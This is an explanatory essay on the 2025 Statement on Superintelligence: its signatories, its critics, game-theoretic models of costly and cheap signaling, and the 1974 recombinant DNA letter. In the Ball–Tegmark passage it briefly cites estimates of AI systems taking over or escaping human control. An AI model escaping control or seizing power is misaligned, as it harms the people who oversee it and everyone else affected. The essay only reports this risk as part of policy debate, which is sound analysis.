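# Do Statements Calling for a Superintelligence Ban Achieve Anything? The Charge of Costless Signaling

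## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the complaint against it

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models have announced that they intend to build it. The institute had published open letters on AI before, most famously a March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Much of the argument over the 2025 statement is about whether such letters achieve anything.

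### The text

The operative sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only if two conditions were both met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must give the project "strong" backing.

A preamble lists the worries behind the sentence, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and possible human extinction. It also says the organisers aim to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The phrasing closely follows that of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning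 about extinction published in May 2023, whose organisers gave the same purpose. By the organisers' own fairly modest standard, the text succeeds if people learn who opposes the race, even if the race doesn't slow down.

The sentence does not specify whether a legislature, a treaty or the companies themselves should do the prohibiting. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, reported it as a call on the AI labs to halt. The sentence also sets no technical threshold and names no inspector or body to declare that scientific consensus has been reached. The 2023 pause letter was more specific on some of these points, setting a fixed term and naming OpenAI's GPT-4 as the limit.

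Signatories interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website dates to March 2026, although the text announces the October launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who also signed, interprets the statement narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He takes it to mean that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. On that reading, ordinary AI development could continue, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is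 many years away should expect the prohibition to change little in the meantime.

The vagueness has a practical reason. Ishual and a co-author circulated a similar ban statement among AI safety researchers. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, they explain that nearly every potential signatory prefers different wording, and that any change means going back to everyone who has already signed. They also wanted a sentence that someone with no background in AI could remember and repeat. One reader who replied had privately circulated the institute's text before its release, and thought the organisers had secured some of the major names first.

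### Who signed and who did not

The list of signatories grew quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put it at more than 700 names on launch day, and Nolan, writing the same morning, put it at more than 1,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising over 15,000. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 when he wrote, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety gave over 50,000. The institute's newsletter for the month is titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but its body text says "almost 65,000".

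The published counts after that conflict. The statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaigning group. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website had shown 134,015. The institute filters signatures for spam and duplicates, which might account for a drop, but it does not explain the gap on either page. The lower figure is safer to use because it is more recent and comes from the page where people sign. If it is right, the statement nearly stopped gaining signatures after its first ten days.

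The mixture of signatories drew the press's attention. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work underlies current AI, along with Russell and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The figures from American politics ranged from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. So did Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The entertainers and celebrities included Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

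The leaders of the frontier AI companies did not sign. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, noted the absence of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk of xAI, as well as David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited every chief executive of a US frontier AI company to sign, and that none did. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, and Musk had signed that year's pause letter.

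The institute lists researchers below the top leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, along with a few executives of smaller AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI.

### The complaint

Critics dismissed the statement within days. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) accused the signatories of "deluding themselves that signatures alone can override the momentum of innovation". Its main evidence was that more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter and the companies kept releasing stronger models. Harrison Dupré, who was more sympathetic to the cause, wrote that the 2023 letter "pretty much did nothing" and left open whether its successor would have any effect. In Spain, the blogger Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo» firmada por Steve Wozniak*,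 compared banning superintelligence to banning rain in Galicia, a famously wet region. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* was milder, calling the letter "more symbolic than practical" but still a sign that people are starting to grapple with the subject.

Some critics add that enacting a ban would be dangerous. The Mindplex critic thinks that research would move to China and to criminals, and he says he favours building superintelligence at full speed. This is an objection to the policy, and it would apply even if statements were very effective. The same is true of much of what the policy analyst Dean Ball argued against the blogger Scott Alexander, who defended vague declarations as a first step towards specific plans.

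The charge of futility combines two claims, that a signatory gives up nothing by signing and that the text obliges no one to do anything. Either can be true without the other. A civil servant who signs a public protest may lose a job over a document that binds nobody. A company that signs a contract to do what it already planned to do is legally bound but gives up nothing.

A signature that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of conviction, because even people who care little about a cause will give one. Most people on the list seem to have sacrificed nothing by signing. The institute asks ordinary signatories to confirm an email address, and its staff review the names. An actor or a retired admiral who signs gives up no income from AI and takes on no duty.

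Signing is riskier for some people than for others, though. An OpenAI researcher who signs is publicly calling for a ban on one of their employer's aims. People outside the companies hesitate too. Ishual's post mostly lists reasons that safety researchers gave for not signing a call for a ban they agreed with: some did not want to expose themselves, some did not feel expert enough, and some thought the safety community had limited political capital and should save it for a crisis. The people who collected these reasons were trying to change the researchers' minds, and the reasons may partly be polite excuses. Still, they would be odd reasons to give if signing had no downside.

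The chief executives' refusals to sign also suggest that signing has unwelcome consequences, though less clearly, since they may simply disagree with the text. But the online post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* cites remarks by Musk and Hassabis that they would slow down if they could, and one by Amodei wishing for more time. If those remarks were sincere, disagreement explains only part of the refusal, and the rest looks like a wish to avoid awkward questions from investors, staff and journalists.

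A signatory may also have already spent money on the problem, which costs more than signing. The investor Albert Wenger writes in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* that he and his wife had held back from earlier appeals for a pause but had helped fund research on the danger for several years.

Critics are right that the statement obliges no one to do anything, and its organisers do not claim otherwise. The AI company researchers who signed it could go back to work the next morning without breaking any promise. The critics' inference that nothing will follow is open to dispute, because a non-binding statement might still lead other people to make binding rules.

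### Statements, pledges, commitments and laws

This argument often lumps together four kinds of document, including statements and pledges. In a statement, such as the October 2025 text, the signatories say what they believe or what others, usually governments, should do. In a pledge, they promise something about their own conduct. Had the institute written a pledge, signatories might have promised not to work on superintelligence, invest in it or sell computing power for it until the two conditions were met. Far fewer people in the industry could have signed that without changing their lives, and outsiders could have caught those who broke it.

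A reader who replied to the post about company heads explained why the distinction matters to them. An executive might sincerely want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone, since that would only give the lead to a rival. That position is consistent, but onlookers tend to take a call for a prohibition as a promise about the speaker's own behaviour, and they will accuse the executive of hypocrisy when the company carries on. The reader suggested stating in the text that any implied commitment applies only if the world succeeds in coordinating.

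A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own products or procedures, such as testing a model for certain dangers before release. It covers the organisation that does the work, which a statement by outsiders cannot do. However, the firm usually writes the commitment itself and can usually change it. In December 2025 the institute announced that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments.

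Unlike all of these, a law is enforced by a state and applies to people who never agreed to it. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the autumn of 2025, requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. It does not prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. No country has enacted the kind of ban the signatories want, although legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for one in September 2026.

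Defenders of statements usually have in mind one of two ways that signatures could lead to a law. One is through the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American think-tank analyst who developed the idea in the 1990s. A legislator who proposed banning superintelligence with no visible support would risk looking like a crank. Signatures from Hinton, Bannon and Rice give that legislator political cover with both parties. Ishual gives a similar account, in which experts signal that a ban is a good idea, some politicians then try to advance legislation, and the experts' signal is one of many factors that decide whether they succeed.

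The other route is through norms, which are shared expectations about conduct. People who break them face disapproval or other penalties. Norms can work without a law, as when scientists decline to collaborate with someone who has broken one or a journal refuses the resulting paper. If enough respected people declared it unacceptable to build superintelligence under present conditions, a company that went ahead might find it harder to hire or to raise money. But signatures create a norm only if people go to the trouble of showing their disapproval and the company cares about it.

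### Four outcomes to look for

Whether a statement achieved anything depends on where one looks, and critics and defenders often look in different places. Four outcomes cover most of what either side has in mind:

1. The signatories' own conduct. Do people who signed stop the work they warned about, refuse money for it or leave their jobs, or do they carry on as before?
2. Public opinion. Do more people come to hold the view, or discover that others hold it too?
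3. The legislative agenda. Do lawmakers introduce bills, hold hearings or take up the demand in their campaigns?
4. Binding rules. Does anyone with the power to enforce a restriction adopt one?

The claim that signing requires no sacrifice mostly concerns conduct, because people who gave up nothing to sign have not shown that they will give up anything later. The claim that the text obliges no one mostly concerns rules. A statement could fail on both counts and still shift opinion or put a bill on the agenda, which is roughly what an organiser who talks about common knowledge hopes for.

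It is hard to show that the statement caused any of these outcomes. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of American adults already agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, so similar numbers in later polls would not be evidence that the signatures persuaded anyone. Laws raise the same difficulty. Anyone who credited the signatories with all of that autumn's AI legislation would wrongly include Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September 2025, about three weeks before the statement appeared.

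## Whether a message that costs nothing can change what people do

The complaint about costless signatures is that a message is worth little if people who don't mean it can send it as easily as people who do. Economists began to formalise this argument in the 1970s. Economists, sociologists and political scientists later identified several situations in which costless messages change behaviour anyway. Defenders of the 2025 statement mostly rely on one of these, usually without the mathematics.

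### Signatures as evidence of conviction

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify good workers when it cannot observe their ability before hiring them. Asking applicants doesn't help because, as an MIT lecturer points out, they will all say they are good employees. But an action can help the employer tell them apart if it is easier for good workers than for bad ones.

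In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the firm and others are worth 2, and schooling doesn't change what they are worth. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting time and tedium as well as fees. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the schooling nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he would get without it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers get the schooling, which confirms the employer's belief that workers with schooling are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. The employer can't use schooling to tell the workers apart if the requirement is below 1, because everyone meets it, or above 2, because nobody does.

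The same reasoning applies to a list of names. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people an organiser approaches are sincere, meaning that they would give something up to stop superintelligence, and that the other 60 just like to be seen supporting good causes. If signing is pleasant and requires no sacrifice, all 100 sign, and the chance that any given signer is sincere is 40 percent, the same as before the list existed. Now suppose signing carries some risk, so that all 40 sincere people sign but only 15 of the 60 insincere ones do. The list shrinks to 55 names, and the chance that any given signer is sincere rises to 40/55, or about 73 percent.

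The risk helps only because it deters the insincere more than the sincere. If it drove away three quarters of both groups, 10 sincere and 15 insincere people would sign. The list would be much shorter, but still only 40 percent sincere. Spence treats this difference in signaling costs as a precondition for any signal to stay informative. The term "costly signal" is therefore slightly misleading, because a hardship that everyone feels equally doesn't show who is sincere.

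Spence also had in mind people who signal rarely. Job applicants enter the market a few times in their lives and have little reason to build a reputation for honest signals, so the cost of schooling makes their signals credible instead. But some signers of the 2025 statement, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have warned publicly about AI for years, and governments and journalists will keep asking for their opinions. Signing a warning they didn't believe could damage their reputations, even though the signature itself was free.

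States have a similar problem when they threaten war, because a government that would back down still wants to look resolute. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their threats credible. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not they go on to fight. Or they can tie their hands by creating a situation in which voters will punish them if they back down.

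Most signatories of the 2025 statement gave up nothing to sign it and face no penalty if they later act against it. A pledge not to work on superintelligence would have created such a penalty, provided that people were watching and would object if a signatory broke it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of cost by separating when the sender incurs the cost from whether it depends on what the sender does later. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

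| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | A researcher gives a year's salary to a campaign against superintelligence |
| Reducible | Now, but following through recovers some of it | A company deposits money and gets it back if it keeps a promise not to build superintelligence |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | A donor signs an irrevocable contract to fund the campaign for ten years |
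| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking a promise | An engineer publicly promises to resign if the employer starts a superintelligence project |

Quek then ran experiments on how credible people find signals with each kind of cost. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, even small ones helped. Quek's subject is international politics, so the result may not carry over to open letters. If it does, it weakens the defence of signing on the ground that it costs a little, because a mild risk of embarrassment would make a signatory no more believable than no risk at all.

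### What free messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a graduate game theory course, starts from the critics' position. The receiver can always ignore every message. The sender then has no reason to choose words carefully, which in turn gives the receiver no reason to listen. Game theorists call this babbling. Sometimes it is the only possible outcome, for instance when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the facts are.

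At the other extreme, if sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between, when a better-informed sender wants something slightly different from the receiver. The sender can then credibly report only which of several ranges their information falls in.

For example, suppose the danger from superintelligence is a number between 0 and 1. A scientist knows the number, but a legislator considers every value equally likely. The legislator wants the strictness of the law to equal the danger, while the scientist wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the law's strictness and the strictness they want.

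If the legislator took the scientist's figures at face value, the scientist would add 0.1 to each of them. The legislator can work this out and so won't take them at face value. Two crude messages do better. The scientist says "low" if the danger is below some cut *c* and "high" if it is above. The legislator responds to each message with the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". The arrangement is stable if a scientist whose number falls exactly on the cut finds the two responses equally good. That scientist would like a law of strictness *c* + 0.1, so this target has to lie halfway between the two responses:

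*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4

The solution is *c* = 0.3. The legislator sets the law at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high". The borderline scientist wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. One costless word from a biased source therefore reduces the legislator's expected squared error by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing.

A third message is impossible in this setting. Wolitzky shows that each cut must equal twice the previous cut, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, if the first cut is at *x*, the second is at 2*x* + 0.4 and the third at 3*x* + 1.2. Three messages would require the third cut to be at 1, the top of the scale, but 3*x* + 1.2 is greater than 1 for every positive *x*. A bias below 1/12 would allow a third message, and a bias of 1/4 or more would rule out even two.

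So an alarm from experts who lean towards caution can move a reasonable legislator even though raising it cost them nothing. But the alarm has to be imprecise. In the example, "high" covers 70 percent of the scale, so the legislator learns that the danger is substantial but not how substantial. A one-sentence statement is about as imprecise. The model also suggests that critics would do better to ask whether the signatories would have signed whatever the evidence was than whether signing cost them anything. If a legislator thinks a particular signatory would have signed regardless, the legislator should disregard that signature.

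The 2025 statement has tens of thousands of signatories with different biases. Wolitzky describes models in which a receiver who consults two biased experts can learn everything they know, because both expect to suffer if their reports disagree. Signatories of an open letter face no such penalty. Still, a shared bias is a poor explanation for agreement between Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, which is a good reason to care more about the variety of names than about their number.

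Someone who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are can sometimes still be believed about a comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller doesn't mind which. Praising both goods would tell the buyer nothing useful, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if an activist dislikes most new technology, a legislator might still believe them about which technology is worst, and the 2025 statement does single out superintelligence from the rest of AI. Wolitzky isn't sure how robust results like this are, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might recommend the one they prefer to sell instead of the better one.

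*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, in which people can say anything without penalty, to information that nobody can falsify. Most signatures fall somewhere in between, because someone who signs a sentence they believe to be false loses some self-respect, and perhaps some standing with colleagues.

### Finding out what everyone else thinks

In all these models, a sender tells a receiver something about the facts or about the sender. The organisers of the 2025 statement mainly hoped that people would learn about one another from the signatures.

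The game theorist Michael Chwe has argued that public events often matter because everyone present can see that everyone else has received the same message. Suppose ten researchers at one company would each criticise its plans in public if at least four colleagues did so too. A survey finds that all ten are unhappy, and the surveyor privately emails each of them the result. Each now knows the result but can't be sure that the others have read the email, or that they trust their colleagues enough to act on it. If the surveyor instead reads the result aloud at a staff meeting, most of that doubt goes away, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

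The economist Timur Kuran explained how such a group can stay silent for years. People who expect to suffer for an unpopular opinion profess the popular one, and each mistakes the others' pretence for conviction. Kuran called this preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, list it among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were such a surprise. It may also explain why an organiser would want signatures even after a favourable poll. Poll respondents are anonymous, and a legislator considering an unusual bill wants to know who will support it under their own name.

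Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the standard account of how one person's action sets off another's. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting.

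If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by a second person with a threshold of 2, someone still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. He concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

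In general, if *r* is the share of people taking part now, the share who will take part at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Applied to signing instead of rioting, the model explains some things that organisers do. In the crowd that stalled, an organiser who privately persuades one of the two people with a threshold of 2 can launch the list with two names, and the other 98 will follow in order. Securing famous names before the launch, as the Future of Life Institute seems to have done, works the same way. The organisers of the similar ban statement that went round AI safety researchers proposed that people who were afraid of signing alone could agree to sign once a certain number of their peers had.

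The model also fits the chief executives who say they would slow down if they could. If each will stop only after a rival stops, nobody has a threshold of 0, and nobody stops even if they all want to. Macy and Evtushenko give the extreme case, a crowd in which everyone needs just one other person to go first, so everyone waits forever. The online post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* calls the executives' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief" and urges employees to press their leaders to sign, so that the belief becomes harder to repeat.

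Real crowds may be less sensitive to one person's absence than the crowd in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model with slightly unpredictable people, who sometimes join before they reach their threshold and sometimes hold back after it. With small errors, about 3 percent of decisions on average in one version, most of the sensitivity to a single missing person disappeared. Someone who joined early by mistake could even start a cascade in a crowd where no one was otherwise inclined to go first. Chwe objected that the outsized importance of early movers depends heavily on the assumption that communication never runs both ways. People who can discuss their thresholds may be able to act together.

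A more basic limit on applying this to open letters is that people have one threshold for signing and another, presumably much higher, for doing something hard. A cascade that puts 70,000 names on a list is evidence that many people needed few others to sign first, but it is little evidence of how many others would have to give up a salary before they did the same.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink applied similar reasoning to governments in 1998. In their account, activists first persuade a few states to adopt a norm. After a tipping point, at roughly a third of the world's states, many others follow quickly, partly to keep their standing among their peers. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone argues about it. In their example, about 60 governments supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

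Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm needs critical states as well as numbers, meaning states whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. Britain and France could be critical to a ban on landmines because they produced them, while a country that had never made or used landmines could not. For superintelligence, the critical parties are the few countries and companies that might be able to build it. On this account, the signatures of the frontier companies' chief executives, which the list lacks, would matter more than those of another 10,000 private citizens.

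### Dean Ball's objection and the replies

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the statement is pleasant to sign because its vagueness hides the drawbacks of a ban. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". He thinks that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that an organisation strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that odd, since Krishnan doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon, so a ban on it should stop very little.

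Ball described the harms he expects from a ban in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball thinks any definition would cover systems that people would want. He imagined one that had largely solved mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. He also saw a problem with the condition for lifting the ban. Researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, he said, and under a ban only an officially approved group could do so. That group would have a monopoly and might become a global government cartel, and Ball named tyranny when asked for his nightmare scenario.

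The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a vague aim first, so that everyone knows others care about it, and work out specific plans afterwards. He also asked why even Ball's version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Defenders of the statement offered two precedents: the abolition of slavery and, from Tegmark, child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the statement basically common sense and said he had signed it knowing it wasn't a detailed policy. He recalled colleagues at OpenAI saying they needed to sell the public on human-level AI, or people would be angry and not let the company build it. If company staff did talk like that, they thought public opposition could stop the company.

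Mowshowitz applied Ball's test to the alternative to a prohibition. If that alternative is to build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, he argued, it "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. He denied that these were the only two choices. Another participant pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in a single body.

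Ball conceded that the analogy with abolition made sense and said he would have stayed silent if the text had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by the clause about waiting for proof of safety, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball, and Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. But Ball's position is coherent. A declaration that nobody should ever build something is a moral stance and needs no institutions to carry it out, whereas "not until" implies that someone will judge when the time has come, and Ball mainly fears whoever would make that judgment.

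Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He added that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence, and that he would rather work on practical, incremental improvements. In the debate he also predicted that many signatories had much vaguer worries than Tegmark's. If a regulator with union representatives on its board had to approve each new model, it might block a safe and useful one for displacing workers.

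Tegmark told Ball that the statement's vagueness "was not a bug, but a feature". He compared the statement to early demands for a law against child pornography, which created the political will for experts to settle the definitions. He also said a law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the US government, and require companies to show independent experts that a system won't cause them, as drug companies do with side effects. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. He said aviation regulators check specific properties of specific parts and never ask anyone to prove that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent checks for something as general as AI. In closing, he said Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

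That remark was fair, since Tegmark, whose institute published the text, defended something closer to drug approval when pressed. He also agreed that the signatories had many reasons for signing. Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a national security threat, Bannon worried about American workers depending on handouts, and religious leaders thought the project harmful to human dignity. A legislator can infer from such a list that these people dislike the current race, but not which bill they would support or what they would give up for it.

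The defenders are right that people can agree on an aim before anyone has designed a way to achieve it, as the campaigns against slavery and child labour show. But those campaigns come to mind because they succeeded. People have also agreed on aims for which nobody ever found a tolerable design, and we can't tell from the precedents which kind of aim a superintelligence ban is.

Ball and Tegmark would probably have disagreed about the statement even if it had spelled out the drawbacks of a ban. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 percent if companies remain free to release it without regulation. Tegmark's estimate makes a licensing body with sweeping powers look well worth its drawbacks, while Ball's makes it look disastrous.

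### What signing costs, and whom

Many people who agreed with a ban statement much like this one still refused to sign it, which counts against Ball's view that signing is too pleasant. Their reasons included reluctance to be exposed, lack of expertise and the wish to save political capital, and the organisers recorded about ten others from AI safety researchers.

Many of the reasons for not signing were about wording. Some researchers thought a term was ambiguous, or wanted the sentence to be more rigorous or to mention their own main concern. Others agreed with the core of the statement but said it didn't accurately capture their views, which the organisers accepted as a good reason not to sign. Some were comfortable stating facts about AI but felt a position on policy needed more thought. Some wouldn't support a permanent ban, or objected that the text included no way to lift it. The organisers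 answered that no ban is permanent and that they wanted one about as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some thought governments would find superintelligence too attractive to give up. Some who already spoke out in public saw no point in adding their names to a one-sentence summary.

Not all of these objections to signing describe costs. Someone who thinks a signature is redundant, or that governments will never agree, is saying that signing would achieve little. The objections about wording do describe a cost, the discomfort of endorsing a sentence one thinks is slightly wrong. Fear of exposure is also a cost, and so is the loss of political capital, if signing now leaves people with less influence later.

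But a cost alone doesn't make a signature a signal in Spence's sense, and this one deters the wrong people. Discomfort over the wording weighs most on careful people who have thought hard about the problem, and hardly at all on someone who signs whatever a friend sends round. A signature from the general public becomes slightly less informative because some of the most serious people don't sign.

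Statements can also hurt people who never signed them. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, and complains that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, whether or not they wanted a pause. Because people face this mockery whether or not they signed, facing it doesn't prove that a signatory is sincere.

The risk of signing also depends on who signs. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more people to join a strike than tenured teachers would, because a small group of strikers is easy to punish. Likewise, a tenured professor who signs the 2025 statement and takes no money from AI companies risks little more than an argument with colleagues. A junior researcher at a frontier AI company risks annoying the people who decide on promotions, and has little to gain from signing unless the researcher cares about the outcome.

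A reader can therefore learn a good deal from a few signatures by people inside the companies. Suppose again that 40 percent of a group is sincere, but the group is now company researchers, and signing is risky enough to deter most of them. Say 20 percent of the sincere sign and 5 percent of the insincere. Out of 1,000 researchers, 80 sincere and 30 insincere people sign, so a reader can be about 73 percent confident that any given signer is sincere, the same as in the earlier example with its much longer list. Of the 890 who don't sign, 320 are sincere, or about 36 percent. This is only slightly below the original 40 percent, so a researcher's absence from the list is almost no evidence that they disagree with it.

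## The 1974 recombinant DNA letter and the pause that followed

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments. They worked in the field and promised to hold off themselves, and historians know of nobody who ignored the request. The conference that followed at Asilomar, California, has become a standard comparison for new technologies. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people have asked whether gene editing and AI each present "another Asilomar moment", and a 2017 meeting on AI borrowed the name.

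Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign piece along with the plasmid, so a laboratory can make large amounts of a frog gene, for example.

### The experiment Paul Berg gave up

The events that led to the letter began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz found a very easy way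 to join DNA and made the hybrid she had planned, but she sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

According to Yi, Berg's caution in suspending the work gave two other scientists a chance to get ahead of his laboratory. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), worked with plasmids and no viral DNA. By March 1973 they had bacteria copying spliced DNA. Later that year they did the same with frog DNA, together with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg had not known about the frog experiment and was upset to lose credit for being first.

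Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. Some of the audience were alarmed at how easy the method was. The co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for an expert panel, and *Science* printed their letter that September. When the Academy asked Singer for advice, she suggested that her friend Berg lead the panel.

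By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Some of them wanted to do the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*, which quotes him as "really shocked". He had given up a scientific first, and others were planning the work anyway. His panel met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to make a public appeal.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

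- Type 1 was building new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those strains lacked it. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

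The signatories asked only for caution over a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted scientists to weigh such plans carefully because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. The frog experiment was of this kind. All other recombinant DNA work could continue. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the request. In a patent case two decades afterwards, a federal judge wrote that the Academy had called for a moratorium on "all recombinant experiments".

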